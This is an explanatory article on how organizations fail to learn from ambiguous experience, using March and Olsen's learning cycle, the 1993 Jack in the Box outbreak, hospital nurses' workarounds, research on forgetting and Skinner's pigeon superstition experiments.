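# Incomplete learning cycles: how organizations draw wrong lessons, or none, from ambiguous experience

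## The learning cycle and the four places where it breaks

Research on organizational learning studies how firms, public agencies and other organizations change their beliefs and actions in response to experience. One of its starting points is *The Uncertainty of the Past*, a 1975 paper by the American organization theorist James March and the Norwegian political scientist Johan Olsen. They described learning as a cycle in which people act on their beliefs, their actions influence what the organization does, the outside world responds, and the response changes what people believe. The cycle is incomplete when at least one of these links fails or is too weak to carry a lesson, and March and Olsen described four ways that can happen.

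### Once round the cycle

A food-poisoning outbreak at the American hamburger chain Jack in the Box illustrates the loop. From mid-November 1992 to the end of February 1993, laboratories confirmed more than 500 infections with the bacterium E. coli O157:H7 in four western states, and four people died. *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, traced the outbreak to the chain's hamburgers. Jack in the Box's parent company, Foodmaker, hired David Theno, a food-safety consultant, to work out why the outbreak had happened and to prevent another. *Looking Back* (Kesler, 2023) recounts what Theno did, from the perspective of an admirer who later worked on his team.

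The cycle starts with individual beliefs. Theno concluded that cooking the patties through would solve only half the problem, because bare hands could also carry the bacterium from raw meat. The second stage is individual action. He pressed for a ban on touching raw patties with bare hands, which no large chain then had, and for closer checks on the cooking. The third stage is organizational action. The chain trained its grill staff to separate and lay out frozen patties with tongs, and to flip each patty one last time and look for pink before taking it off the grill. Restaurant managers watched and recorded these steps several times a day. Two meat suppliers also agreed to test their beef for the bacterium.

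The next stage was the environmental response, which is anything that comes back from outside the organization, such as illnesses, sales, complaints or test results. The suppliers' tests gave Theno's team a stream of data about contaminated lots. The data completed the cycle by changing what the team believed about where contamination entered the supply chain, and so where to look for further controls. Four links connect the four stages: from belief to individual action, from individual to organizational action, from organizational action to environmental response, and from response back to belief.

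Kesler also credits the testing with a large drop in illnesses from American ground beef over the next three decades. One chain's program can't explain all of that drop, because in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule that moved the whole meat industry to the kind of process control Theno favored. The smaller claim, that test results changed where the team looked, doesn't depend on the claim about illnesses.

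Theno also had two advantages that most employees lack. He soon became a vice president, so his proposals turned into company rules. And his tests directly measured what he was trying to control.

### The firm that adapts, and the reasons to doubt it

March and Olsen were answering an earlier, more hopeful account that March had helped to write. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and March described the firm as a system that adapts to feedback. As Kim summarizes the theory in *A Framework and Methodology for Linking Individual and Organizational Learning* (1993), the firm responds to short-term feedback by fairly well-defined rules and to longer-term feedback by more general ones. Somewhere in this hierarchy are "learning rules", which govern how the other rules change.

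A hamburger chain might have a short-term rule to turn up a grill when its temperature drops, and a more general rule to review the cooking time if complaints about raw meat continue. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of the field, describes two mechanisms behind such changes. In trial and error, people use a procedure more often after it has met a target and less often after it has missed. In search, they look through alternative procedures and adopt a better one when they find it.

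Both mechanisms need feedback that shows people what happened, whether it was good or bad, and which procedure was responsible. March and Olsen thought it was often unrealistic to expect this. Schulz (2001), excerpted in *Literature/1975/March*, summarizes their argument that goals are unclear or in conflict, experience can mislead, and interpretation is itself a problem. People then base much of their interpretation on what they already believe and whom they trust, instead of on the evidence.

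The 1993 outbreak had all of these difficulties, even though it received far more investigation than most business failures. Goals conflicted, since the chain wanted patties that were both safe and tender. Events were also unclear. Infections began in mid-November, but the outbreak came to light only in January, when a physician in Washington State reported a cluster of sick children. CDC judged that without the link made in Washington, the other three states might never have recognized the problem. Laboratories in Las Vegas were not using the culture medium that picks out this strain, so at first they did not detect it in any patient. The causes were also hard to establish. The investigators thought undercooking had probably played an important role. They traced the meat to six likely slaughter plants, and from there to farms and auctions in six states, but could not identify any one plant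 or farm as the source.

Goals, events and causes were hard to determine after four deaths, even with a team of epidemiologists. It is reasonable to expect them to be harder to determine in ordinary business, where a manager trying to explain a bad quarter has no such team.

### Where each link breaks

March and Olsen put one break on each link, and the hamburger chain can illustrate all four.

Role-constrained learning breaks the link from belief to individual action. A cook might come to believe that two minutes on the grill leaves the patties underdone, but still take them off at two minutes because the job is to follow the set time.

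In audience learning, the cycle breaks at the next link, between individual and organizational action. In June 1992, a shift leader in Arlington, Washington, faxed headquarters to suggest cooking the regular patties longer; headquarters staff sent her a highlighter pen and looked into the idea but kept the two-minute cooking time, according to Food Safety News' *Publisher's Platform* (2013).

In superstitious learning, the link from organizational action to response is missing. Suppose managers at the chain had taken years without an outbreak as proof that their cooking time was safe. Meat that arrived free of the bacterium would have harmed nobody however briefly they cooked it, so their cooking might have contributed very little to the clean record.

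Learning under ambiguity breaks the last link in the cycle, from response back to belief. *Jack In The Box Sues Supplier Of Hamburger Linked To E. Coli* (The Seattle Times, 1993) reports that Foodmaker sued its meat supplier, Vons, for negligence after the outbreak, and that a Vons spokeswoman replied that proper cooking would have prevented the tragedy. People at each company could look at the same sick customers and conclude that the other company had to change.

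When someone's role prevents them from acting on a lesson, or headquarters does not respond when they do, the organization carries on as before even though someone in it knows better. Schulz describes the result of role-constrained learning as inertia. Superstitious learning, by contrast, can lead an organization to change a great deal for mistaken reasons.

Superstition and ambiguity are harder to tell apart than a diagram of the loop suggests. In Kim's account, superstitious learners see a connection between action and response that has no real basis. Under ambiguity, the organization's action does affect the world, but nobody can see clearly how. To tell which has happened, an observer needs to know the true cause, and the people involved usually don't. The model also explains little about how one person's belief becomes the organization's. Kim's thesis is largely an attempt to fill that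 gap with the idea that colleagues come to share a mental model of how their work fits together.

### Unclear causes, unclear success

The four breaks involve two kinds of uncertainty. Causal ambiguity is uncertainty about which action produced an outcome. Outcome ambiguity is uncertainty about whether the outcome was a success or a failure. They can occur together or separately.

The lawsuit involved only causal ambiguity. Nobody disputed that the outbreak was a disaster, but the two companies disputed who had caused it. Statements in litigation are a poor guide to what managers privately believe, but the investigators' failure to find a single source shows that the uncertainty was real. Good news can be just as hard to explain. By late 1995 customers were coming back to Jack in the Box, and an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times (1995) credited the return of the chain's once-famous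 clown mascot. That may be right, but the chain had also changed how it cooked, and nearly three years had passed, so a marketing manager and a food-safety manager could each have claimed credit for the recovery.

The shift leader's suggestion shows the opposite case. According to Food Safety News, staff at headquarters tested the two-minute patty in the corporate kitchen. On newer grills it sometimes reached 155°F (68°C) or more inside, but on older grills it too often reached only 140°F (60°C) or less, a temperature at which the bacterium can survive for two minutes. It was fairly clear that more time on the grill made the patty hotter and tougher, but not whether a two-minute patty counted as a good one. In its reply, headquarters called the time "appropriate" and warned that longer cooking made the meat tough, so the staff who wrote it had judged the patty largely on texture. The account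 comes from Bill Marler, a lawyer for victims of the outbreak, who chose which documents to print and had every reason to choose damaging ones. But he reproduces the wording of the reply, including the warning about toughness.

An aspiration level is the target against which people judge an outcome a success or a failure. It matters so much because, as Levitt and March observe, organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. Changing the target can turn a success into a failure even when the result stays the same. In 1992 Washington State required restaurants to cook ground beef to 155°F, while other states kept to 140°F. A patty that reached 145°F in the middle would therefore have passed in Idaho and failed in Washington. After the outbreak, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended 155°F generally, and by that standard the same patty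 would have failed in Idaho too.

Governments set those two lines, but most of an organization's targets move with its own history. Researchers commonly assume that an aspiration level follows some kind of moving average of past results. For example, if a restaurant sold 900, 1,000 and 1,100 hamburgers a day in its last three months and its manager aims for the average, 1,000, then a month at 1,050 is a success. After three months at 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300, the target is 1,200 and a month at 1,050 is a failure, so the manager may start changing procedures that were working well.

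### Where the lessons are kept

March and Olsen's cycle locates learning in individuals. This avoids treating an organization as if it had a mind, but when people leave, the organization loses any lesson that only they knew. Levitt and March therefore focus on routines, the rules, procedures and habits in which an organization stores past lessons. They use the word broadly to include forms, strategies and technologies, along with the shared beliefs that support them. Routines can survive considerable staff turnover, but they pass on the lesson without the history behind it.

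In 1982 the same strain of E. coli sickened at least 47 people in Michigan and Oregon who had eaten at a fast-food chain that Kesler identifies as McDonald's. In public the company suggested that the link to its hamburgers might be a statistical anomaly. It also hired a microbiologist, who recommended a new kind of grill that cooked both sides of a patty at once and stayed shut until the time was up. Kesler helped install these grills as an assistant manager at a McDonald's in the late 1980s. He assumed they were meant to speed up service, and it took him more than 30 years to connect them with the outbreak.

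The grill worked whether or not anybody in the kitchen knew why it was there, which is the great strength of a routine. The weakness is that a manager who thought the grill existed to save time would have no reason to hesitate before shortening the cooking time.

### Learning that does not improve anything

In everyday speech, learning means getting better at something or coming to know something true. Some researchers keep that sense. Kim defines organizational learning as an increase in an organization's capacity to take effective action, so a superstitious lesson would not count as learning. Levitt and March define learning as a process in which people draw inferences from history and encode them in routines. If we add March and Olsen's emphasis on individuals, learning is a change in beliefs or routines that follows from experience, whether or not anything improves.

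This second definition is more useful for studying mistakes. If learning meant improvement, the claim that learning helps organizations would be true by definition, and nobody could test it. If learning means a process, researchers can ask how often it helps, and often it does. Studies of American aircraft factories from the 1930s onward found that the labor cost of each airframe fell as the total number built went up. The labor cost of the nth airframe was roughly that of the first multiplied by n to the power of −a, where a is a constant that measures how fast the factory improves. If a is 0.32, for instance, each doubling of the total cuts the labor cost of an airframe by about a fifth. Researchers have since found similar curves for many other products, though the rate varies a good deal between industries.

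An airframe factory repeats nearly the same task many times and can count the hours each time. Organizations learn most of their lessons from fewer and more ambiguous events, and Levitt and March stress that the processes that produce real skill also produce superstition and false inference. They do not conclude that organizations should give up on learning from experience, because the alternatives of calculation, bargaining, and letting competition weed out failures also lead to mistakes.

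## When people learn but the organization does not act on it

In role-constrained learning and audience learning, a person's lesson can be sound and still go to waste. In the first, the person's job leaves no room to act on it. In the second, the person acts on it, but with no clear effect.

### Fixing the problem and moving on

Hospitals are a good place to study how roles affect learning, because nurses constantly run into problems and have strong reasons to care about them. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, report on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals and interviews with twelve nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain what they found.

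They counted 194 failures. In 28 of these, someone had made an error, such as preparing a patient for a colonoscopy before the specialist had reviewed her case and found that she shouldn't have one. The other 166 were problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing, late or wrong, or something got in the way. For instance, a medication hadn't arrived, or the kitchen had sent a diabetic patient a regular meal. Each nurse met a problem about every hour and a half. We can learn more about this break from problems than from errors, because a nurse who can't find a medication knows it straight away, but people don't notice their own errors while they are making them.

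A nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen one night. She walked to another unit, took what she needed from its stock and brought back extra sets for her colleagues. It took a few minutes, and her patients got clean beds. But nobody responsible for linen found out that the ward had run short, and the other unit now had less. Nurses at other hospitals said they often dealt with similar shortages by having supplies sent over in a taxi.

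Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving, in which the nurse gets what she needs to continue caring for the patient but does nothing about the cause. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause. They counted a response as second-order even if the nurse only mentioned the problem to a manager or the department responsible, but nurses met this standard for only 7% of the problems.

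One of the exceptions began when an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him on his specialized bed, although the ward nurse protested that the bed had to go back. Half an hour later, intensive care phoned to ask for it. The ward nurse could simply have returned it, but she also phoned the intensive-care nurses' manager to explain what had happened so that it wouldn't happen again. She began by saying "I don't want to get anyone in trouble", which she would hardly have needed to say if she had felt that such a call was an ordinary part of her job.

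The percentages come from a small group of people. About a third of the observation time was at one hospital, and only an hour and a half was at another. Still, the basic pattern was much the same from site to site, and with a split of 93 to 7, the percentages could be off by a lot without reversing the result.

### What in the role stops the action

A written rule, like the hamburger cook's set time, is the simplest kind of role constraint, and it is what Schulz means by rigid bureaucratic rules. But no rule stopped the nurse from reporting the linen shortage, so something else about her job must have stopped her.

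Part of the answer is that 91% of the problems involved information or materials that had failed to reach the nurse from somewhere else, such as the pharmacy or central supply. The nurse saw the shortage, but her job was to look after patients, not to manage supplies such as linen. The people who could have prevented the next shortage worked in another department and didn't see this one.

Tucker and Edmondson add three explanations, all of which sound like good management. Hospitals encourage nurses to take personal responsibility for solving problems, and nurses who do so tend to leave shared procedures unchanged. Hospitals also staff their wards tightly. Nine of the ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average, to finish caring for their patients. Finally, hospitals had taken managers away from the daily work of the ward in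 the name of empowerment, so nobody with authority over other departments was nearby. *Managing routine exceptions* (2002), an earlier paper based on the same 239 hours, also attributes the pattern to the design of the nurses' work.

Nurses' expectations reinforced this. Seventy percent of those interviewed believed their manager wanted them to handle daily disruptions on their own, and asking for help could look like incompetence. When nurses did need help, they usually asked someone they were close to instead of the person best placed to correct the problem. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially good at working around small problems. Unfortunately, they were probably also the people who knew most about what kept going wrong.

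The result is inertia because the nurse's belief has changed but her actions stay within her role. The hospital orders and delivers linen as before, and the ward runs short again. The workaround also removes the pressure to do anything about the shortages. It uses up time the nurse might have spent on the cause (coping with failures took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift), and seven of nine nurses reported being gratified when they found a way round an obstacle. Exhaustion builds up more slowly and makes nurses even less likely to pursue causes. Meanwhile, the manager sees a ward where patients get what they need. Tucker and Edmondson warn that when managers hear about no failures, it is more likely that they aren't around or aren't receptive enough to be told than that no failures occurred.

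It is less clear how much of this is role-constrained *learning*. March and Olsen's category requires the person to have drawn a lesson, but an observer on a ward cannot see what a nurse has concluded. Some nurses had drawn one, since five of the twelve interviewed said that many of their problems originated in other departments. Others may have fetched the linen and never thought about it again, in which case they had no lesson for their role to keep them from acting on. The 93% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on role-constrained learning among these nurses.

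### Speaking up without a clear effect

Reporting a problem is an individual action, and the organization may still not act on it. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* describes an earlier report by Tucker and colleagues, from 2001, in which nurses likewise communicated 7% of the problems they met. Only one instance led anyone to change the system so that the problem would be less likely to recur.

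Accounts of audience learning differ on what goes wrong at this point. Kim says that the individual's effect on what the organization does is ambiguous. Schulz, in the excerpt in *Literature/1975/March*, gives the example of a staff unit, specialists who advise the people running operations. The unit develops powerful new solutions, but the organization doesn't use them because its culture resists change.

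The two readings have different consequences for the person involved. Schulz's specialists can see that nothing happened, and may reasonably conclude that nobody wants their advice. In Kim's version, a person who makes a suggestion may see the organization change, or partly change, without knowing whether the suggestion contributed. That person might give up on a method that was working, or take credit for a decision that managers had already made. Kim's reading fits March and Olsen's interest in ambiguity better, but Schulz's is easier to study because a researcher can check whether anyone put a proposal into practice.

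The most relevant evidence comes from research on employee voice, which means speaking up at work with ideas or concerns meant to improve how things run. Little of it tests March and Olsen's category directly. Researchers have mostly studied what makes people speak up, such as whether they feel safe, and how organizations with more voice perform. Nieberle and Fladerer, in *Voice Echoes*, note that the field goes back 50 years but that scholars have only recently begun to focus on the consequences of voice. Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues (2024), in *Voice is not enough*, use the word "nascent" to describe theory about what happens to an idea after someone voices it.

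Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno (2021), in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, followed a health-care team for 31 months and tracked 208 ideas that its members raised with people who had more power. Most were rejected immediately. Yet 49 ideas that seemed to have failed were eventually implemented, 41 to 74 weeks after they were first proposed. Other team members had remembered them and raised them again, in some cases after the person who first proposed them had left the team or stopped pushing.

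Kim's word "ambiguous" roughly describes those proposers' experience. Somebody who suggested a change in January and left in June would have good reason to think it had led to nothing, even if the team adopted it the following winter. The organization would then have completed its learning cycle without the person who started it seeing the result. This was a single team, so the figure of 49 is weak evidence of how often ideas survive elsewhere.

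Listeners rejected ideas early on for different reasons. Some thought an idea unimportant or unworkable, but they often misjudged it because they didn't know what people in other jobs could do. Some didn't understand the problem that the idea was supposed to solve. Others didn't want to take away work that more powerful colleagues regarded as theirs, or to give those colleagues work they wouldn't welcome. A medical assistant with a good idea could face any of these obstacles, and a better argument would help with only some of them.

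Kerrissey, Satterstrom and two colleagues later interviewed nurses at four hospitals and identified two obstacles to their ideas. Psych Safety's *Overcoming Walls and Voids* summarizes these as walls, such as a dismissal or an empty promise, and voids, where people may welcome an idea but then lose it because nobody is responsible for it. A flat dismissal resembles Schulz's unused solutions, while the void is closer to Kim's version, since a nurse whose manager welcomed an idea may wait a long time before deciding that nothing will come of it.

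People whose suggestions get no response eventually stop making them. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues on her floor used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." A researcher who arrived at that point would find nurses who knew about problems but kept quiet, and might well blame their job descriptions when the actual reason was that earlier suggestions had been ignored. Repeated audience learning can thus produce silence that looks just like role-constrained learning.

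### Two questions that separate the breaks

Once it is clear that a person has drawn a lesson, two questions help show where the learning cycle stopped. Did the person act on the new belief? If so, can anyone trace an organizational decision to that act?

If the night-shift nurse had worked out why linen kept running short, but her job kept her from reporting it, this was role-constrained learning. The nurse who phoned about the bed did act, and her call gave the manager the chance to tell all the intensive-care nurses about the rule. If the manager told them, the nurse's call led the organization to act. If the manager agreed to tell them but then forgot, it was audience learning.

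Answering the second question takes time. An observer who had checked each of the 49 rejected ideas after six months would have wrongly classed all of them as audience learning. Answering it also takes a record of where each idea came from, or someone who remembers, because a team can adopt a suggestion in a different form and under somebody else's name.

A considered refusal is harder to classify. Jack in the Box's headquarters turned down the Arlington shift leader's suggestion, and that decision is easy to trace to her fax. The restaurants cooked as before, so this is audience learning in the sense that her action didn't change what the organization did. But somebody had read her message. If headquarters went wrong, it was in how staff there judged a patty, and a better channel for suggestions would only have delivered the same fax to people applying the same standard.

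### Breaks inside the organization's memory

Kim adds two stages to March and Olsen's loop. A person can store a lesson in a mental model of how the work fits together, and colleagues can come to share that model and build routines on it. These stages create three more places where the cycle can break.

Situational learning occurs when someone solves a problem but doesn't keep the solution for later use. Kim's example is crisis management, in which people deal with each emergency and carry nothing over to the next. Some of the nurses' quick fixes probably belong here. A researcher could check by asking a nurse the next day what the hospital should change. If she had a clear answer, she had learned something, and her role might have stopped her from using it. If she had never thought about the question, the lesson was lost before her role could have any effect.

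In fragmented learning, individuals hold a lesson that the organization doesn't share. Kim gives the example of universities, whose professors may be leading experts on finance or management while the university can't apply that expertise to its own affairs. In *What Is an Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schon describe how research firms, design offices and software companies lose new understanding when the people who have it leave. The same can happen when staff resign from an AI company. Fragmented learning can overlap with audience learning, but it can also occur when nobody has spoken up, as when a finance professor has never offered the university any advice.

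Kim's third addition, opportunistic learning, is usually deliberate. Managers bypass the organization's shared beliefs and procedures because following them would take too long. IBM did this when it set up a team outside its normal bureaucracy to develop its personal computer, and the team finished in record time. Listing this among the failures is a little odd, and Kim allows that waiting for the whole organization to change may be undesirable. But opportunistic learning still breaks the link between shared memory and action, which is harmful if the memory that the team bypasses contains a warning it needed.

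### How quickly lessons fade

A lesson can pass through all of these links and still not last. Kim imagines one organization that loses all its records overnight but keeps its people, and another that keeps its records but has to replace everyone. He thinks the first would be easier to rebuild, because most of what an organization knows is in people's heads and only they know how to use the rest.

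*Does organizational forgetting affect vendor quality performance?* (2015) gives some idea of how fast knowledge disappears under ordinary conditions. It covers 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers of one car manufacturer. Quality gains from practice alone shrank by more than 16% a year, and gains from deliberate initiatives shrank by 13%. If those rates held steady, a gain from practice would halve in about four years, and a gain from an initiative in about five.

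The losses were smaller when suppliers had built the knowledge into technology than when it was held in routines or by people. McDonald's preserved a lesson in the same way with its two-sided grill.

*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Quality Knowledge Gained Through Spillover?* (2020) studies suppliers that sold similar parts to both a car maker and a maker of commercial vehicles. Significant spillover occurred at 93 of 191 suppliers, meaning knowledge developed with one buyer also improved quality for the other. Gains from spillover faded by about 19% a year, compared with 11% for gains from working with a supplier directly. Knowledge in routines again faded faster than knowledge in technology, and this time also faster than knowledge held by people.

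These findings complicate the idea that routines preserve lessons best, because a written procedure can survive for years while its benefits fade. However, both supplier studies infer forgetting from a decline in quality, which can have other causes, such as worn machinery or a part that has become harder to make.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error leads an organization to focus more on safety and less on goals such as innovation. As the memory of the error fades, the organization shifts its focus back to those other goals and recreates the conditions for another error. They developed this theory from the losses of two NASA space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on drug companies.

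UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 companies studied had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to win approval for a new one, and having to add a boxed warning to a label. Afterward, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing, and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. This caution declined over time. The researchers list possible causes including staff turnover, new executives, reorganization, pressure from investors, and complacency after a long period without errors.

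"Forgetting" may be too strong a word for some of this, because patents and trials show where a company directs its effort, not what its staff remember. A company might cut back on testing because it had finished investigating the problem and permanently changed its procedures. The decline looks like a loss because of the claim that weaker caution leads to further errors. That claim is harder to establish than the decline itself, since serious errors are rare at any one company.

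Governments seem to have the same difficulty. Stark and Head's *Institutional amnesia and public policy* draws on interviews with 100 senior policy practitioners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Stark and Head object to the idea that a failed policy at least leaves a lesson, because the institution may not retain it.

### When it is better not to act

Job boundaries and layers of approval also block bad lessons, although the blocked lessons described so far have mostly been good ones. Many of the lessons people draw are bad, and an organization that acted on all of them would be in serious trouble. For example, if any nurse could reorganize the hospital's linen supply after one difficult night, the change would probably make the next shift's work harder.

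Some theory supports the objection. As Kim notes, Levitt and March caution that fast, precise learning can mean making mistakes faster and committing too early to an inferior technology. Schulz describes a 1981 simulation by Daniel Levinthal and March in which organizations searched for new technologies without being sure how well each one worked. Fast learners adapted quickly to both correct and false signals, while slow learners were harder to mislead but took longer to respond to correct ones.

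A much simpler model than theirs shows the trade-off. Suppose a manager rates the need for a change from 0 to 100, starts at 0, and moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the rating in each new report. A manager who moves halfway jumps to 50 after one false report of 100, while a manager who moves a tenth of the way reaches only 10. If the need is real and every report gives a rating of 100, the fast manager passes 90 after four reports and the slow one after 22. Which is better depends on how many reports are false and how much damage 18 more failures would do.

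Even the slow manager eventually learns, but only because the reports keep coming. If the nurses fix every shortage themselves and tell nobody, the rating stays at 0 after 22 failures, or after 200. The case for slow learning is therefore a good reason to stop one nurse from changing the supply system on her own, but little reason for her to keep the shortage to herself.

Reporting every problem would be impractical, though. At the rate Tucker and Edmondson observed, ten nurses would encounter more than 50 problems in an eight-hour shift. No manager could investigate all of them, and writing them up would take time away from patients. But most of the problems were simple, and nurses often had similar ones in a row, so counting the most common ones would capture much of the information.

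Suggestions need a filter too, and a filter is only as good as its ability to tell sound ideas from unsound ones. Imagine 400 suggestions, of which 100 are sound. Managers who accept a quarter of them at random will on average adopt 25 sound ideas and 75 unsound ones, the same mix they started with. Compared with adopting every suggestion, they will have avoided 225 bad changes and lost 75 good ones. Whether that leaves the organization better off depends on how much harm or benefit each change would have brought. Random selection is an extreme case, but people who reject an idea because it encroaches on a powerful colleague's work aren't selecting for soundness either. Satterstrom and colleagues point out in *Voice is not enough* that even careful research on idea quality finds that many good ideas meet such barriers.

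They also see value in a thoughtful refusal. If managers consider an idea and explain why they are rejecting it, the person who proposed it can learn from the reasons and then drop the idea, try something different or come back with a better case. The organization is still protected against bad ideas, and the employee at least finds out what happened to the suggestion.

Organizations are also likely to overrate their filters, because managers can often see a bad idea fail after they adopt it, but they rarely find out how a good idea they rejected would have worked. Jack in the Box's headquarters turned down longer cooking in the summer of 1992, and for several months nothing suggested that this had been the wrong decision.

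## How superstitious learning produces confident wrong lessons

In superstitious learning, people draw a convincing lesson from an outcome that their action did not cause, or did not cause in the way they think. It often starts when months pass without bad news, which is easy to take as proof that a decision was right. The nurses who kept quiet about shortages may have known something useful that never reached the organization. A superstitious lesson is wrong, but it often does reach the organization and change what it does.

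### A severed link or a misspecified one

In March and Olsen's model, as Kim describes it, superstitious learning occurs when the link between organizational action and environmental response is broken. Levitt and March define it more broadly, as occurring when "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but people are wrong about how actions and outcomes are connected.

Suppose a hamburger chain starts an advertising campaign and its sales rise by 10%. If the whole rise came from a competitor's closure, managers who credit the campaign are superstitious by either definition. If the campaign added two percentage points and the closure added eight, the link between the campaign and sales is weak but not severed, so March and Olsen would probably treat this as learning under ambiguity. Managers who credit the campaign with all ten points still have the connection wrong, which meets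 Levitt and March's definition. The same is true of managers who credit the slogan when customers came for the coupon printed underneath it.

The broader definition is more useful in practice, because few actions have no effect at all, and overestimating a small effect can be expensive. It is also vaguer, because nobody's idea of cause and effect is exact, so almost every lesson is misspecified to some degree. The definition therefore relies heavily on the word "compelling" to separate superstitious learning from other learning. Managers have learned superstitiously if they are sure the campaign brought in all the new customers, but not if they think it may have helped.

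In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, a study of confidence that outgrows competence, Zollo (2005) credits Levitt and March with introducing superstitious learning as an organizational phenomenon in 1988. But March and Olsen had applied the idea to organizations in 1975. Schulz, in the excerpt in *Literature/1975/March*, thinks the term probably comes from a book on mathematical models in the social sciences that Charles Lave and March published that same year. Levitt and March contributed the broader definition and described the conditions that make superstitious learning likely.

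### What the pigeons learned

In 1948 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described accidental learning in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He kept eight pigeons hungry, at 75% of their normal weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock-driven food hopper swung within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

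Skinner thought that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food arrives. That makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthens the habit. One bird, fed once a minute, developed a hop from side to side. After Skinner turned off the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly stopped.

He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to bowlers who twist their arms after letting go of the ball. The bowler illustrates a misspecified link. The twisting and the ball's path are related because the throw influences both, but the twisting doesn't steer the ball.

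Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the work with much closer observation. Four of their pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged eight seconds. An observer recorded each bird's activity. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings. Later in the interval, each settled on one activity and usually kept at it until the food came. For all four, that activity eventually became pecking at the wall where the food appeared.

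The way the pecking developed was hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were most often doing this when food arrived. Accidental reward should have strengthened this behavior, but the birds abruptly stopped it and began to peck. One switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in any earlier session. Pigeons peck to eat, and Staddon and Simmelhag thought most of the birds were making a feeding movement in anticipation of food, though they accepted that this did not explain every case.

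Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, disagreed with both accounts. In their first experiment, four pigeons fed every 15 seconds behaved almost identically. They circled away from the hopper after eating, then stepped, bobbed and bumped along the hopper wall, but never pecked it. Accidental habits should have differed more from bird to bird. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding probably brings out parts of a pigeon's natural search for food. They also trained two birds to peck and two to turn before feeding them on a timer. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, these birds also tended to end up making similar movements along the wall.

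Skinner stood by the experiment, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated it many times, often as "a surefire lecture demonstration". In *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, Ono (1990) argued that the critics' experiments emphasized how birds behave once their habits have settled, and so may not be true replications. This is a fair objection to Staddon and Simmelhag, who ran some birds for more than 100 sessions. It has less force against Timberlake and Lucas, whose birds showed the common pattern within the first two sessions. The critics have the stronger evidence, partly because Skinner's paper contains only one quantitative record, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out.

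The effect is also weaker in people. Ingvarsson and Fernandez recount a 1987 experiment in which Koichi Ono gave 20 students three levers to operate while a timer alone controlled the rewards. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behavior. Zollo suggests that the pigeons' hunger may explain part of the difference. Accidental reward could also just be a weak influence on behavior.

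Another experiment in the same review, by Aeschleman and colleagues, is closer to a manager's situation. Some participants had to keep the word "bad" from appearing on a computer screen, although nothing they did affected it. Those who saw the word rarely or never were significantly more confident than the other groups that they had found a method that worked. A manager whose job is to prevent food poisoning is in a similar position, because most of the time no one gets sick. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that the result rests on what people said about their control, not on how they behaved. That is a serious problem for a theory of habits, but it matters less here because superstitious learning in organizations is largely about what people are convinced of.

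### When every routine succeeds

Levitt and March's argument depends on how much success or failure reveals about what the organization did, and they describe several conditions in which it reveals very little. In very good times, when targets are low, or when people reinterpret results favorably, only an exceptionally bad routine will fail. In very bad times, when targets are high, or when people reinterpret results pessimistically, no routine will succeed.

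A small model shows what trial and error does in the first case. Suppose a restaurant chain has two equally good staff scheduling routines, and both always meet the target. Let p be the probability that managers choose the first routine, starting at 0.5. Each success makes managers more likely to repeat their choice, so choosing the first routine raises p to p + 0.2(1 − p), and choosing the second lowers it to 0.8p.

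If the managers happen to choose the first routine three times in a row, p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.68, then 0.744. They now favor it by almost three to one, even though the second routine would have succeeded as well. The chance that their first three choices are all the same, whichever routine they choose first, is about 41%.

Nothing in the rule favors either routine. With probability p, the managers choose the first and p rises by 0.2(1 − p). With probability 1 − p, they choose the second and p falls by 0.2p. The expected change is therefore

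p × 0.2(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.2p = 0.

Over many choices, p usually ends up near 0 or 1, because it moves quickly when the managers are undecided and tends to get stuck when they have a strong preference. At p = 0.5, either choice moves it by 0.1. At p = 0.95, choosing the first routine again moves it by only 0.01. Choosing the second would move it by 0.19, but they choose it only one time in 20. After 100 choices, the chance that p is either below 0.05 or above 0.95 is more than 90%.

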